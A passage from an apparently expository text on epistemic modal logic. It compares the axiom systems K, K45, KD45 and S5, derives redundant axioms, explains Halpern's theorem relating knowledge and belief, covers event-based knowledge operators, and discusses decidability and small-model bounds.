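Halkjær From proves the truth lemma once, for system K plus any set of extra axioms. The lemma for K5 then applies to any set that includes K5, and the lemmas for the truth axiom, the symmetry axiom and K4 work the same way. *Formalized Soundness and Completeness of Epistemic Logic* (2021), a paper on the same project, presents this as showing that such arguments are compositional. The file doesn't treat K45 separately, but it already has the two lemmas K45 needs. KD45 would require one more lemma, because the file has no consistency axiom.

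The file also states completeness under a weaker hypothesis than the textbook does. In Isabelle, a hypothesis cannot range over models with every possible type of world at once. Halkjær From therefore assumes only that a formula is valid in those models of the class whose worlds are sets of formulas. This is enough to prove completeness because the canonical model is one of them. Soundness holds for worlds of any type, so a formula valid in these models is valid in every model in the class.

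Bentzen's proof is about 1,500 lines long, and only about two thirds of the code is necessary for completeness. For S5, it uses the truth axiom, K4 and the symmetry axiom instead of K3, K4 and K5, so that it is easy to adapt to weaker systems by dropping an axiom and the matching condition. An early version represented sets of premises as lists, which allowed proofs by induction on the length of the list. The final version uses sets, because a finite list cannot represent a maximal consistent set, which is infinite.

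In *A Modular Proof of Semantic Completeness for Normal Systems* (2025), Bilotta, Maggesi and Perini Brogi chose a method that also covers Löb's logic. Their worlds are finite lists because they include only formulas relevant to the one they want to refute, and the models are finite too. Most of their code is common to all seven systems. For each system, they mainly have to supply the accessibility relation and a proof that it has the right properties. For Löb's logic, this relation has to exclude infinite paths, which the canonical relation does not.

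Formalized Formal Logic, a Lean 4 project, treats K3 to K6 and the symmetry axiom as instances of the pattern ◊ⁱKᵐp → Kʲ◊ⁿp, where each exponent is the number of times the operator is repeated and can be zero. K4, which is Kp → KKp, has m = 1, j = 2 and the other exponents zero. K5, in the form ◊p → K◊p, has m = 0 and the other exponents 1.

The numbers also determine the condition on R. Suppose the pattern has i ◊'s and m K's before the arrow, and j K's and n ◊'s after it. The condition is that if t is i steps from s and u is j steps from s, then some world is m steps from t and n steps from u. For K5, i, j and n are 1 and m is 0, so that world must be t itself, and t must be one step from u, which is the Euclidean condition. The project calls any system built from such axioms a Geach logic, after the philosopher Peter Geach, and K45, KD45 and S5 all qualify.

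## How do the systems differ in strength, and which axioms are redundant?

One axiom system is *stronger* than another if it proves everything the other proves and something more. K, K45, KD45 and S5 are listed here from weakest to strongest. K45 has all the axioms of K, and KD45 has all the axioms of K45. S5 has all the axioms of KD45 except K6, which it can still prove because K6 follows from K3, as noted earlier.

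To show that each system also gains something, we need a formula that it proves and its predecessor does not. The Open Logic Project's *Showing Systems are Distinct* illustrates the usual method, which is to find a model in the weaker system's class where an axiom of the stronger system fails. By soundness, the weaker system cannot prove that axiom. For our three steps, these models are enough:

| Step | Countermodel | What fails |
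|---|---|---|
| K to K45 | two worlds and a single arrow, from s to t; p is false at t | K5 at s |
| K45 to KD45 | one world and no arrows | K6 |
| KD45 to S5 | the false-belief version of the rain example | K3 at s, where K¬p is true and ¬p is false |

A model needs at least two worlds to separate K from K45 or KD45 from S5. A single world either has an arrow to itself or has no arrows. Both relations are transitive and Euclidean, so they satisfy the axioms of K45 as well as K. Only the relation with an arrow is serial, and it is also reflexive, so it satisfies the axioms of S5 as well as KD45.

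### Deriving K4 from K3 and K5

Every reflexive Euclidean relation is transitive, which suggests that S5 does not need K4 as an axiom. *Completeness and Complexity* sets the proof as an exercise, with a hint to go through the symmetry axiom, φ → K¬K¬φ. That axiom follows from K3, K5 and propositional logic:

1. K¬φ → ¬φ, by K3.
2. φ → ¬K¬φ, from line 1 by propositional logic.
3. ¬K¬φ → K¬K¬φ, by K5.
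4. φ → K¬K¬φ, from lines 2 and 3.

The proof of K4 also needs generalization and K2:

1. Kφ → K¬K¬Kφ, the symmetry axiom with Kφ in place of φ.
2. ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ, by K5.
3. ¬K¬Kφ → Kφ, from line 2 by propositional logic.
4. K¬K¬Kφ → KKφ, from line 3 by generalization and K2.
5. Kφ → KKφ, from lines 1 and 4.

Suppose the agent knows φ. By line 1, she knows that she is not aware of being ignorant of φ. If she were ignorant of it, negative introspection would make her aware of that, so she must know φ. She can draw this conclusion herself, so she knows that she knows φ.

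*Relations between Propositional Normal Modal Logics* (Goré, Heinle and Heuerding, 1997) lists exactly which instances of the axioms such derivations require. Deriving K4 takes one instance of K3 and two of K5, one of them with an extra K in front. A theorem prover for system K can check the result from these three premises, even if it has no rules for S5.

K4 is therefore redundant in S5, but many authors list it anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "philosophical transparency" as the reason, since positive and negative introspection are both important principles about knowledge. The derivation also means that anyone who accepts system K and K3 but denies that people always know what they know must reject K5.

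K4 is also worth keeping on the list because it is redundant only given K3. If we start with K3 and K5 and drop K3 to allow false beliefs, we lose positive introspection too. The three-world model used earlier to show that Euclidean relations need not be transitive is a countermodel, because Kp is true at s and KKp is false there. The model is serial, so even K5 and K6 together do not prove K4. A countermodel needs at least three worlds, because every Euclidean relation on two worlds is transitive.

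K45 and KD45 thus need K4. They also need K5, as a model with two worlds, s and t, shows. Each world has a loop, there is an arrow from s to t, and p is true only at t. The relation is reflexive and transitive, so K3, K4 and K6 hold. But K5 fails at s, because the agent does not know p there and considers it possible that she does. KD45 also needs K6, because K4 and K5 hold at the world with no arrows but K6 fails there. Of the axioms K3 to K6, S5 needs only K3 and K5, since the other two follow from them.

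### Other axioms for S5

Added to K1, K2 and the two rules, each of these sets of axioms gives S5:

- K3 and K5
- K3, K4 and K5
- K3, K4 and the symmetry axiom
- K4, K6 and the symmetry axiom
- K5, K6 and the symmetry axiom

The derivations above cover the first two sets. The Open Logic Project's *Proofs in Modal Systems* supplies the missing steps for the others, including the fact that K4 and K5 are interchangeable given the symmetry axiom. The five-line proof of K4 used only the symmetry axiom and K5, not K3 directly. For the other direction, the symmetry axiom gives ◊φ → K◊◊φ. By K4, ◊◊φ implies ◊φ, so K◊◊φ implies K◊φ. This gives K5 in the form ◊φ → K◊φ.

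We also have to derive K3 from sets that do not contain it:

1. Kφ → KKφ, by K4.
2. KKφ → ¬K¬Kφ, by K6 in the form "she never believes both a formula and its negation".
3. ¬K¬Kφ → φ, the contrapositive of the symmetry axiom for ¬φ.
4. Kφ → φ, from lines 1 to 3.

This is the axiomatic counterpart of the earlier result that a symmetric, transitive and serial relation is reflexive.

### What an agent believes about her own beliefs

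K45 and KD45 do not prove K3, but in their models, as shown earlier, the agent believes every instance of it. A set of worked exercises on Gabriel Uzquiano's website, *problems*, derives K(Kφ → φ) from K5 without using K3, K4 or K6. The proof considers two cases:

1. ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ, by K5.
2. K¬Kφ → K(Kφ → φ), by generalization and K2, because ¬Kφ implies Kφ → φ.
3. Kφ → K(Kφ → φ), in the same way, because φ implies Kφ → φ.
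4. K(Kφ → φ), from lines 1 to 3, because either Kφ or ¬Kφ is true.

In the false-belief version of the rain example, the agent at s is wrong about the weather but still believes that if she believes it is dry, then it is dry.

In the paper on certainty, Halpern states a much more general result:

*S5 proves φ if and only if KD45 proves Kφ.*

S5 proves φ exactly when KD45 proves Kφ. Halpern remarks that experts undoubtedly knew this but that no proof seemed to be in print. The direction from KD45 to S5 is easy to prove. If KD45 proves Kφ, then so does S5, because it is stronger, and φ follows by K3 (Kφ → φ).

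For the other direction, take a proof of φ in S5. We show by induction that KD45 proves Kχ for every line χ of that proof.

- If χ is an instance of K1, K2, K4 or K5, it is also an axiom of KD45, and generalization gives Kχ.
- If χ is an instance of K3, then Kχ is the formula K(Kφ → φ) that we have just proved.
- If χ follows by modus ponens from θ and θ → χ, then KD45 already proves Kθ and K(θ → χ), so it proves Kχ by K2.
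- If χ is Kθ and follows from θ by generalization, then KD45 already proves Kθ, and another generalization gives KKθ, which is Kχ.

The last line of the S5 proof is φ, so KD45 proves Kφ.

This works because the worlds that a KD45 agent considers possible form a cluster, and a cluster is an S5 model. She may not be in that cluster, but as far as she can tell, she is. She therefore believes that her beliefs obey all the laws of knowledge, and she cannot find out by reflection alone that some of them are not knowledge.

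The proof never used K6, so the theorem also holds with K45 in place of KD45. K45 and KD45 therefore prove the same formulas of the form Kφ. K45 does not prove ¬K(false), because its agents can have contradictory beliefs. It does prove K¬K(false), so every agent believes that its beliefs are consistent, even an agent who believes everything.

S5 proves φ exactly when system K plus K5 proves Kφ, so even K4 is unnecessary here. Dropping K4 leaves only one gap in the induction, and it is filled by K(Kφ → KKφ), which is also derived from K5 alone in the exercises. In the three-world model, the agent at s believes p without believing that she believes it, but she does believe that if she believes p, she believes that she believes it.

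System K is different, because if it proves Kφ, it also proves φ. To show this, *problems* deletes the outermost K's from every line of a proof of Kφ, so that K(p ∧ Kq), for example, becomes p ∧ Kq. Instances of K2 become tautologies such as (φ ∧ (φ → ψ)) → ψ. A line Kχ obtained by generalization becomes χ, which the original proof already proved. The result is a proof of φ. The method also works for system K plus K6, since ¬K(false) becomes ¬(false). But K5 becomes ¬φ → ¬Kφ, the contrapositive of K3, so the method fails for K45 and KD45, which lack K3.

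Halpern's theorem is about one agent's view of herself. With two agents, KD45 proves K₁(K₁p → p) but not K₁(K₂p → p), because agent 1 may think agent 2 is mistaken.

Halpern used the theorem to relate knowledge to certainty, meaning belief with probability 1. Suppose a single probability function covers all the worlds. The laws of certainty are then exactly those of KD45, and φ is provable in S5 exactly when the agent is certain of φ in every such model. The agent can be certain of something false, but the worlds where this happens have total probability 0.

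### Removing nested operators

Applying K2 to K(Kφ → φ) gives KKφ → Kφ. K4 is the converse, so KKφ and Kφ are equivalent in K45, and hence also in KD45 and S5.

The corresponding equivalence for disbelief, between K¬Kφ and ¬Kφ, requires K6. K5 gives ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ, and the converse follows from K4 and K6 by the argument used earlier for Moore's sentence. K45 does not prove the converse, because at a world with no outgoing arrows K¬Kφ is true and ¬Kφ is false.

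K¬Kφ → ¬Kφ is exactly what K45 lacks. If we add it as an axiom and apply it to K¬K(false), which K45 already proves, we get ¬K(false), which is K6.

Halpern lists these two equivalences among five that together remove all nesting of K's in KD45. (The paper prints the second without the ¬ on its right-hand side.) The other three are:

- K(φ ∧ ψ) is equivalent to Kφ ∧ Kψ.
- K(φ ∨ Kψ) is equivalent to Kφ ∨ Kψ.
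- K(φ ∨ ¬Kψ) is equivalent to Kφ ∨ ¬Kψ.

The first equivalence holds in system K. For the second, suppose the agent believes φ ∨ Kψ but does not believe ψ. By K5 she believes that she does not believe ψ, so she believes φ. Conversely, if she believes φ, she also believes the weaker φ ∨ Kψ, and if she believes ψ, then by K4 she believes Kψ and therefore φ ∨ Kψ. The third equivalence has the same proof with K4 and K5 exchanged. None of these proofs uses K6, so all three equivalences hold in K45.

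We simplify a formula starting with the innermost nested K's. We write whatever follows the outer K as a conjunction of disjunctions, distribute K over the conjunction, and move the inner K-formulas out of the disjunctions. For example, K(p ∧ (q ∨ ¬Kp)) means the agent believes both p and "either q, or I do not believe p".

1. K(p ∧ (q ∨ ¬Kp)) is equivalent to Kp ∧ K(q ∨ ¬Kp), by the first equivalence.
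2. This is equivalent to Kp ∧ (Kq ∨ ¬Kp), by the third.
3. This is equivalent to Kp ∧ Kq, by propositional logic.

So the agent believes p and q. The method also works in K45, except that K¬Kφ becomes ¬Kφ ∨ K(false) instead of ¬Kφ. It does not work across agents, because K₁K₂p has no equivalent without nesting.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stronger Systems* compares modal systems by how many distinct *modalities* they have. A modality is a string of operators, such as K◊K. With negations included, KD45 and S5 each have six: φ, Kφ, ◊φ and their negations. Every longer string is equivalent to one of the six. K45 has ten, because K◊φ, ◊Kφ and their negations are also distinct. At a world with no arrows, K◊φ is true although ◊φ is false, and ◊Kφ is false although Kφ is true. System K has infinitely many modalities.

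KD45 and S5 therefore treat nested operators in the same way. Their differences all come from formulas without nesting, such as Kp → p, that relate what the agent believes to what is true.

### The fifteen logics

We can add the five axioms, K3 to K6 and the symmetry axiom, to system K in 32 combinations, but these produce only fifteen different logics, as Goré and colleagues note. The table shows the logics under their usual names, in which D stands for K6, T for K3 and B for the symmetry axiom. The row labels are axioms, and the other entries are logics.

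| Further axioms | Without K3 or K6 | With K6 | With K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | K | D | T |
| symmetry | KB | DB | TB |
| K4 | K4 | D4 | S4 |
| K5 | K5 | D5 | S5 |
| K4 and K5 | K45 | KD45 | S5 |
| symmetry, with K4 or K5 or both | KB5 | S5 | S5 |

S5 appears four times in the table and accounts for thirteen of the 32 combinations. Each logic contains those to its left in the same row, because K3 implies K6. Girlando and Montesi call the arrangement the S5-cube, after its strongest member.

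The step from K to K45 skips two intermediate logics, the ones with only K4 or only K5. The other two steps in our order skip none. The only logics above K45 are KD45, KB5 and S5, so there are two routes from K45 to S5, one through KD45, which adds consistency and then truth, and one through KB5, which adds the symmetry axiom and then consistency. Neither KD45 nor KB5 contains the other. KB5 does not prove the consistency axiom K6, because a single world without arrows is symmetric, transitive and Euclidean. KD45 does not prove the symmetry axiom, which fails at s in the false-belief version of the rain example.

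Halpern's theorem holds for exactly the six of the fifteen logics that prove K5. Each of the six contains system K plus K5 and is contained in S5. Those two systems prove the same formulas of the form Kφ, so every logic between them proves the same ones too. The other nine logics are contained in S4 or TB. Both have K3, so they prove Kφ only when they prove φ. Neither proves K5, so neither they nor any logic contained in them proves that the agent believes K5.

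## Can the correspondence be stated without formulas?

Economists and game theorists usually reason about knowledge without formulas or axiom systems. They work with *events*, which are sets of worlds. The event "it is raining" is the set of worlds where it is raining. "And" becomes the intersection of two events, "not" becomes the complement, written ¬E, and one event implies another if it is a subset of it. Knowledge is an operation that turns each event E into another event:

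K(E) = the set of worlds s with R(s) ⊆ E.

R(s) is still the set of worlds accessible from s, so K(E) is the event that the agent knows E.

This approach goes back to Aumann's *Agreeing to disagree* (1976), a paper about common knowledge. Two people have common knowledge of an event if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. With events, one can write this as an infinite intersection. A formula cannot be infinitely long, so a logic needs an extra operator to express common knowledge.

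Aumann's model gives each agent a *partition* of the worlds instead of an accessibility relation. An equivalence relation divides the worlds into the cells of a partition, so Aumann's agents are S5 agents. Samet (2010), in *S5 knowledge without partitions*, explains the cells by a signal the agent observes. Two worlds are in the same cell if they produce the same signal.

*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) has an example in which a doctor's five possible worlds fall into the cells {a, b} and {c, d, e}. Let E be {a, b, d, e}. The first cell lies inside E, but the second contains c, which is not in E, so K(E), the set of worlds where she knows E, is {a, b}. At d, E is true but she does not know it. K(K(E)) is also {a, b}, so whenever she knows E, she knows that she does. If F is {a, c}, each cell is partly inside F and partly outside it, so K(F) and K(¬F)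 are both empty, and she never knows whether F is true.

Fagin and colleagues note that the event-based and formula-based approaches agree on every formula. In any S5 model, the worlds where φ is true form an event, and applying the operation K to this event gives exactly the worlds where Kφ is true. But many events correspond to no formula. If there are infinitely many worlds, there are uncountably many events, while a language with countably many basic propositions has only countably many formulas.

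### The axioms as statements about sets

The axioms translate as follows, with S for the set of all worlds:

| Principle | Version for events |
|---|---|
| distribution | K(E) ∩ K(F) = K(E ∩ F) |
| truth | K(E) ⊆ E |
| positive introspection | K(E) ⊆ K(K(E)) |
| negative introspection | ¬K(E) ⊆ K(¬K(E)) |
| consistency | K(∅) = ∅ |
| generalization | K(S) = S |

Tautologies and modus ponens need no translation, because ordinary facts about sets take their place. Aumann later used *monotonicity* instead of distribution, the condition that if E ⊆ F, then K(E) ⊆ K(F). Monotonicity follows from distribution, because if E ⊆ F, then E ∩ F = E, so K(E) = K(E ∩ F) = K(E) ∩ K(F).

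Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, assumes only truth and monotonicity, so there may be worlds outside K(S). The agent can never know that she is in one of them, because K(¬K(S)) lies inside ¬K(S) by truth and inside K(S) by monotonicity, and is therefore empty. Rathke concludes that the agent cannot know whether she knows everything, and attributes the failure of K(S) = S to a non-reflexive accessibility relation. But every accessibility relation gives K(S) = S, since R(s) is always a subset of S, so no accessibility relation can represent an agent who violates this condition.

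### Which operations come from a relation?

Suppose we have an operation on events but no accessibility relation. Halpern proves that the operation comes from some relation exactly when it satisfies the following condition for every collection of events E₁, E₂ and so on, finite or infinite:

K(E₁) ∩ K(E₂) ∩ … = K(E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ …).

In other words, the agent knows each event in the collection exactly when she knows that they all hold. The collection may be uncountable or empty. If it is empty, both intersections are S by convention and the condition becomes K(S) = S.

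Every operation that comes from a relation satisfies the condition, because R(s) lies inside each of the events exactly when it lies inside their intersection. For the converse, we have to recover the relation from the operation. Let R(s) be the intersection of all events the agent knows at s, so that t is accessible from s if t belongs to every event she knows there. This relation gives back the original operation:

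1. If she knows E at s, then E is one of the events in the intersection, so R(s) ⊆ E.
2. By the infinite-intersection condition, she knows R(s) itself at s. If R(s) ⊆ E, then by monotonicity she also knows E.

The second step would fail if she knew each of infinitely many events but not their intersection.

Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, recovers the relation from single worlds, making t accessible from s if the event {t} is consistent with what the agent knows at s. This gives the same relation because, by monotonicity, she knows some event that excludes t exactly when she knows ¬{t}. Holliday compares this to finding the probability of an event by adding up the probabilities of its members. With countably many worlds, the sum gives the event's probability only if probabilities are countably additive.

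The operation's other properties then determine the properties of R. Truth makes R reflexive, positive introspection makes it transitive, and negative introspection makes it Euclidean. The arguments are the same as for the canonical model, with "she knows E at s" in place of "Kφ is in V". Consistency makes R serial, because K(∅) is the set of worlds that no arrow leaves.

Halpern presents this theorem as the counterpart of soundness and completeness. The proof defines the relation much as in the canonical model, but it works with any given set of worlds, so it doesn't need to build worlds out of formulas.

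If there are only finitely many worlds, there are finitely many events, so the infinite-intersection condition reduces to distribution together with K(S) = S. Halpern's paper claims that distribution alone is enough in this case. But if K(E) is empty for every E, distribution holds and K(S) = S fails. *Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023) lists both conditions, as "distributivity" and "necessitation".

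### Why S5 needs no infinite condition

Aumann had already proved the S5 case of the theorem in 1989, without assuming anything about infinite intersections. He didn't need to because truth, monotonicity and negative introspection together imply the infinite-intersection condition (Halpern's Proposition 2.2).

The proof uses the *fixed points* of the operation K, which are the events with K(E) = E. The agent knows such an event whenever it is true. If her information forms a partition, the fixed points are the unions of its cells.

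1. ¬K(E) is a fixed point for every E. Negative introspection gives ¬K(E) ⊆ K(¬K(E)), and truth gives the reverse inclusion.
2. The complement of a fixed point is a fixed point. If E = K(E), then ¬E = ¬K(E), and step 1 applies. So K(E), the complement of ¬K(E), is always a fixed point too.
3. Any union of fixed points is a fixed point. If one of them is true, she knows it, so by monotonicity she knows the union. Truth gives the reverse inclusion.
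4. Any intersection of fixed points is a fixed point, because it is the complement of a union of complements.

Suppose she knows each of infinitely many events E₁, E₂, …. The intersection of K(E₁), K(E₂), … is a fixed point, so she knows it. By truth, this intersection lies inside E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ …, so by monotonicity she knows that event too. Conversely, if she knows E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ …, then by monotonicity she knows each of the events.

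Monotonicity and truth are enough to handle infinite unions. Negative introspection is what allows us to pass from unions to intersections. Halpern gives three examples to show that none of the three assumptions can be dropped:

| Worlds | K(E) | Missing assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | ∅ if E is {1} or {2, 3}, otherwise E | monotonicity |
| 1, 2, 3, … | E if E leaves out only finitely many numbers, otherwise ∅ | negative introspection |
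| 1, 2, 3, … | S if E leaves out only finitely many numbers, otherwise ∅ | truth |

The agent in the second example satisfies the principles of S4. At world 1 she knows that the number is not 2, that it is not 3, and so on, but she does not know that it is 1. (Halpern's paper also includes the event "not 1", which makes both sides of the condition empty, so the list has to start at 2.)

### A believer without an accessibility relation

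In the third example, which concerns K45, the agent believes an event if it is *cofinite*, meaning that it leaves out only finitely many numbers. She has the same beliefs at every world.

K(E) is always either S or ∅. S is cofinite and ∅ is not, so K(S) = S and K(∅) = ∅, and therefore K(K(E)) = K(E). The event ¬K(E) is also either S or ∅, so K(¬K(E)) = ¬K(E). Both introspection properties therefore hold. Distribution also holds, because the intersection of two events is cofinite exactly when both events are. Truth fails, because at world 1 she believes that the number is not 1.

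Let Eⱼ be the event that the number is not j. Each Eⱼ is cofinite, so she believes it at every world. The intersection of all the Eⱼ is empty, because each Eⱼ excludes j, and she does not believe the empty event. The infinite-intersection condition therefore fails.

No accessibility relation could produce these beliefs. R(s) would have to lie inside every Eⱼ, so it would be empty and she would believe every event, including ∅. But her beliefs are consistent, so she does not believe ∅, and the operation satisfies the event versions of all the KD45 axioms, not only those of K45.

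In a lottery with infinitely many tickets and one winner, an agent can believe of each ticket that it will lose and also believe that some ticket will win. She then rules out every world individually without ruling out all of them together. A probability measure that is only finitely additive can likewise give each ticket probability 0 and the whole set probability 1.

### Why formulas cannot show the difference

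Only a conjunction of infinitely many beliefs could express what is odd about this agent. A formula can combine only finitely many beliefs, and the intersection of finitely many cofinite events is cofinite.

No formula, however complex, can be valid in all KD45 models and fail in the lottery example. Let each basic proposition stand for any event. Every axiom of KD45 is then true at all worlds of the example, and modus ponens and generalization preserve this, so every theorem of KD45 is also true at all of them. By the completeness theorem for KD45, these theorems include every formula that is valid in all KD45 models.

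We can also build an ordinary KD45 model that agrees with the example. Suppose the basic propositions are p₁, p₂ and so on, where pⱼ means that ticket j loses. We add one world, ∞, where every ticket loses, and draw an arrow to ∞ from every world, including ∞ itself. By induction, every formula keeps its truth value at 1, 2, 3, …, and is true at ∞ exactly when it is true at all but finitely many numbers. The step for Kφ works because the agent now believes φ exactly when φ is true at ∞, and in the lottery she believes it exactly when it is true at all but finitely many numbers. No formula expresses that some ticket must win, so no formula can rule out the extra world.

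Halpern points out a parallel in the logic of probability. Countable additivity involves infinite unions, so propositional logics of probability cannot express it. A system that assumes only finite additivity is still complete for countably additive probabilities.

### S5 without a partition

Proposition 2.2 assumes that K applies to every set of worlds. Samet argues that this is often undesirable. If events are meant to correspond to sentences, there should be only countably many of them, and probability theory also often uses a smaller collection of sets. Samet therefore requires only that the collection of events contain S and be closed under complements and finite intersections. The proof of Proposition 2.2 may then fail, because an infinite union of events need not be an event.

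In one of Samet's examples, the worlds are the integers. An arithmetic sequence here runs forever in both directions, like …, −4, −1, 2, 5, …. The events are all the sets formed from arithmetic sequences and the set of positive integers by taking complements and finite intersections. For an event E, K(E) is the largest finite union of arithmetic sequences inside E, or ∅ if E contains no such sequence. Samet proves that this largest union always exists and that K satisfies all the S5 properties.

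The agent knows the remainder when the number is divided by each positive integer. But she never knows whether the number is positive, because the positive integers contain no sequence that runs forever in both directions. The remainders together determine the number, so if a partition described her knowledge, each cell could contain only one integer. If the number were 5, she would then know that it is positive, so no partition can describe her knowledge. The same argument rules out any other accessibility relation.

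The economist John Geanakoplos called the partition approach "completely equivalent" to S5 operators. Samet shows that this is correct if every set of worlds is an event, or if there are only finitely many events, but not in general. No additional axioms would restore the equivalence, because any formula that holds in all partition models is a theorem of S5 by completeness, and every theorem of S5 already holds in the integer example.

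In some other modal logics, the difference affects which formulas hold. In *Complete Additivity and Modal Incompleteness* (2018), Holliday and Litak study an algebraic version of the infinite-intersection condition. They find a formula that cannot be proved from the axioms of a logic Johan van Benthem devised in 1979, although it holds in every algebra that satisfies both those axioms and the condition. This cannot happen with K, K45, KD45 or S5, because each is complete for a class of models with accessibility relations, and all such models satisfy the condition.

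## How hard is it to test a formula, for one agent and for several?

The formula K(p ∧ ¬Kp) means that the agent believes Moore's sentence, "p, but I do not believe p". The proofs from the axioms showed that the formula can be refuted in KD45 and S5 but not in K45. Using models gives the same result faster and also distinguishes K45 from K. The notes to *Completeness and Complexity* record the name "pragmatically paradoxical formula" for it.

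In system K, the formula K(p ∧ ¬Kp) can be true even at a world with an outgoing arrow. Let s and t have arrows to each other but not to themselves, and let p be true only at t. Kp is false at t because an arrow leads from t to s, where p is false. So p ∧ ¬Kp is true at t. At s the agent considers only t possible, so K(p ∧ ¬Kp) is true at s.

In a K45 model, suppose the formula is true at s and some world t is accessible from s. Since p is true at every accessible world, Kp is true at s. Formulas that begin with K have the same truth value at s as at the worlds accessible from it, so Kp is true at t. But ¬Kp is also true at t, which is impossible. So no arrow leaves s, and at such a world the formula is trivially true. KD45 and S5 models have no worlds of this kind, so the formula is never true in them. (Unlike p ∧ K¬p, it does not separate KD45 from S5.)

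An agent in KD45 or S5 cannot believe a Moore sentence such as p ∧ ¬Kp, but *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) shows that she can believe the disjunction of two, (p ∧ ¬Kp) ∨ (q ∧ ¬Kq). Suppose she considers two worlds possible, one where only p is true and one where only q is true. She believes neither p nor q, so the left disjunct is true at the first world and the right disjunct is true at the second. A detective who knows that one of two suspects is guilty, but not which, is in this position.

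A formula is *satisfiable* in a class of models if it is true at some world of some model in the class. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable, so a test for satisfiability is also a test for validity and, by the completeness theorems, for provability. A short argument was enough for Moore's sentence, but we now look for a method that works for every formula.

### Why a finite search is enough

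Testing a formula in a given finite model is easy. We list the formula's *subformulas*, meaning the formula itself and every formula that occurs inside it, from shortest to longest. In that order, we label each world with either the subformula or its negation. A world gets the label Kψ if every arrow from it leads to a world labeled ψ. A formula with m symbols has at most m subformulas, so this takes time at most proportional to m times the size of the model (worlds plus arrows). This assumes that we can immediately read off which basic facts hold at each world, which we can't do if, for example, the worlds are chess positions and p means that White can win.

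Satisfiability is harder to test because there are infinitely many models to try. It is not obvious that a method exists, because every formula of these logics can be translated into first-order logic by reading Kφ as "φ holds at every y accessible from x", and no algorithm can decide validity for first-order logic in general.

The four systems are nevertheless decidable, because of the following fact:

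*Every consistent formula of length m is true at some world of a model in the system's class with at most 2ᵐ worlds.*

The proof uses a smaller version of the canonical model. To test a single formula φ, we need only sets of subformulas of φ and their negations. A maximal consistent set of these formulas contains exactly one of ψ and ¬ψ for each subformula ψ, so there are at most 2ᵐ such sets. As before, V/K is the set of formulas ψ for which Kψ is in V, and for system K we draw an arrow from V to W whenever V/K ⊆ W. The truth lemma then holds for the subformulas of φ by the same proof.

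With the other three systems, the old arrows no longer have the right properties. For example, take S5 and let φ be Kp. The sets are {Kp, p}, {¬Kp, p} and {¬Kp, ¬p}. The set {¬Kp, p} has arrows to all three because it contains no formula that begins with K. But {Kp, p} has no arrow to {¬Kp, ¬p}, so the relation is not Euclidean. In the full canonical model, every set that contains ¬Kp also contains K¬Kp by K5, which blocks the arrow to {Kp, p}, but here K¬Kp is too long to be on the list.

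The remedy is to build introspection into the definition of the arrows:

- For S5, an arrow leads from V to W if V/K = W/K.
- For KD45, an arrow leads from V to W if V/K = W/K and V/K ⊆ W.

The S5 relation is an equivalence relation. In the example, it puts {Kp, p} in its own cluster and joins the other two sets, which gives the ignorance version of the rain example. The KD45 relation is transitive and Euclidean because all the sets along a path of arrows contain the same beliefs and every accessible set contains what the agent believes. S5 doesn't need the extra condition, since K3 already ensures that W contains W/K.

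It remains to show that whenever a subformula Kψ of φ is not in V, some W accessible from V contains ¬ψ. Such a W must also contain V/K and agree with V on every formula that begins with K. If no consistent set met these conditions, the formulas in V/K, together with the K-formulas and negated K-formulas in V, would provably imply ψ. The agent believes the formulas in V/K, and she believes the K-formulas by K4 and the negated K-formulas by K5. By generalization and K2 she would then believe ψ as well, so Kψ would be in V, contrary to assumption.

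By K6, the same argument with "false" in place of ψ shows that the KD45 relation is serial. For K45 we use the same definition as for KD45, but some sets may have no arrows.

One could now test φ by checking every model of the right kind with at most 2ᵐ worlds, ignoring basic propositions that do not occur in φ. There are finitely many such models, but far too many to check in practice. For example, K(p ∧ ¬Kp) has eight symbols, counting the brackets, so the bound is 256 worlds, and there are 2^65,536 relations on 256 worlds.

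### A better procedure

An exercise in *Completeness and Complexity* describes a more sensible search, which also produces a proof from the axioms whenever the formula is valid. The search starts with all the sets of subformulas and their negations that treat "not" and "and" correctly, whether or not they are consistent in the system. It then deletes every set that contains some ¬Kψ but has no arrow to a set containing ¬ψ. A deletion can leave another set without such an arrow, so the search repeats this step until nothing changes. The formula is satisfiable exactly when a remaining set contains it. Each deletion also supplies a proof that the deleted set was inconsistent.

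The exercise treats system K and leaves the other systems to the reader. The procedures for those systems use the altered arrows. The KD45 procedure must also delete any set with no outgoing arrows, and the S5 procedure deletes any set that contains both Kψ and ¬ψ.

Let θ stand for K(p ∧ ¬Kp). The truth values of p, Kp and θ fix a candidate set, so there are eight candidates, four of them with θ. Two of these four contain ¬Kp, which calls for an accessible set with ¬p. But θ requires every accessible set to contain p, so all four systems delete both. The other two contain Kp:

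- In system K they have an arrow to the set with p, ¬Kp and ¬θ, and nothing deletes them.
- In K45 an accessible set would have to contain Kp, like the set it came from, and also ¬Kp, because of θ. So no arrow leaves either set, which K45 permits.
- KD45 deletes both sets because they have no arrows.
- S5 deletes both sets because they contain θ, which is K(p ∧ ¬Kp), but not p ∧ ¬Kp.

| System | Sets left at the end | Sets left that contain θ |
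|---|---|---|
| K | 6 | 2, each with an arrow |
| K45 | 6 | 2, with no arrows |
| KD45 | 4 | none |
| S5 | 3 | none |

This agrees with the argument at the start of the section, but we needed no ingenuity this time. The drawback is that the number of candidates can double with each additional subformula.

### One introspective agent needs few worlds

For a single agent in S5, the bound of 2ᵐ worlds can be reduced to m. If a formula φ of length m is true at some world of an S5 model, it is also true at some world of an S5 model with at most m worlds.

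Suppose φ is true at s. We may assume that every world is accessible from every world, since a single cluster is enough to satisfy an S5 formula. For each subformula Kψ of φ that is false at s, we choose one world where ψ is false. We then delete every world except s and the chosen ones. At least one subformula of φ is a basic proposition, so at most m − 1 subformulas begin with K, and at most m worlds remain.

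Every subformula of φ keeps its truth value at the worlds that remain. We prove this by induction, and only the step for Kψ needs an argument. If Kψ was true, then ψ was true at every world, so it is still true at those we kept. If Kψ was false at some world, it was also false at s, because formulas that begin with K have the same truth value throughout a cluster. We therefore kept a world where ψ is false.

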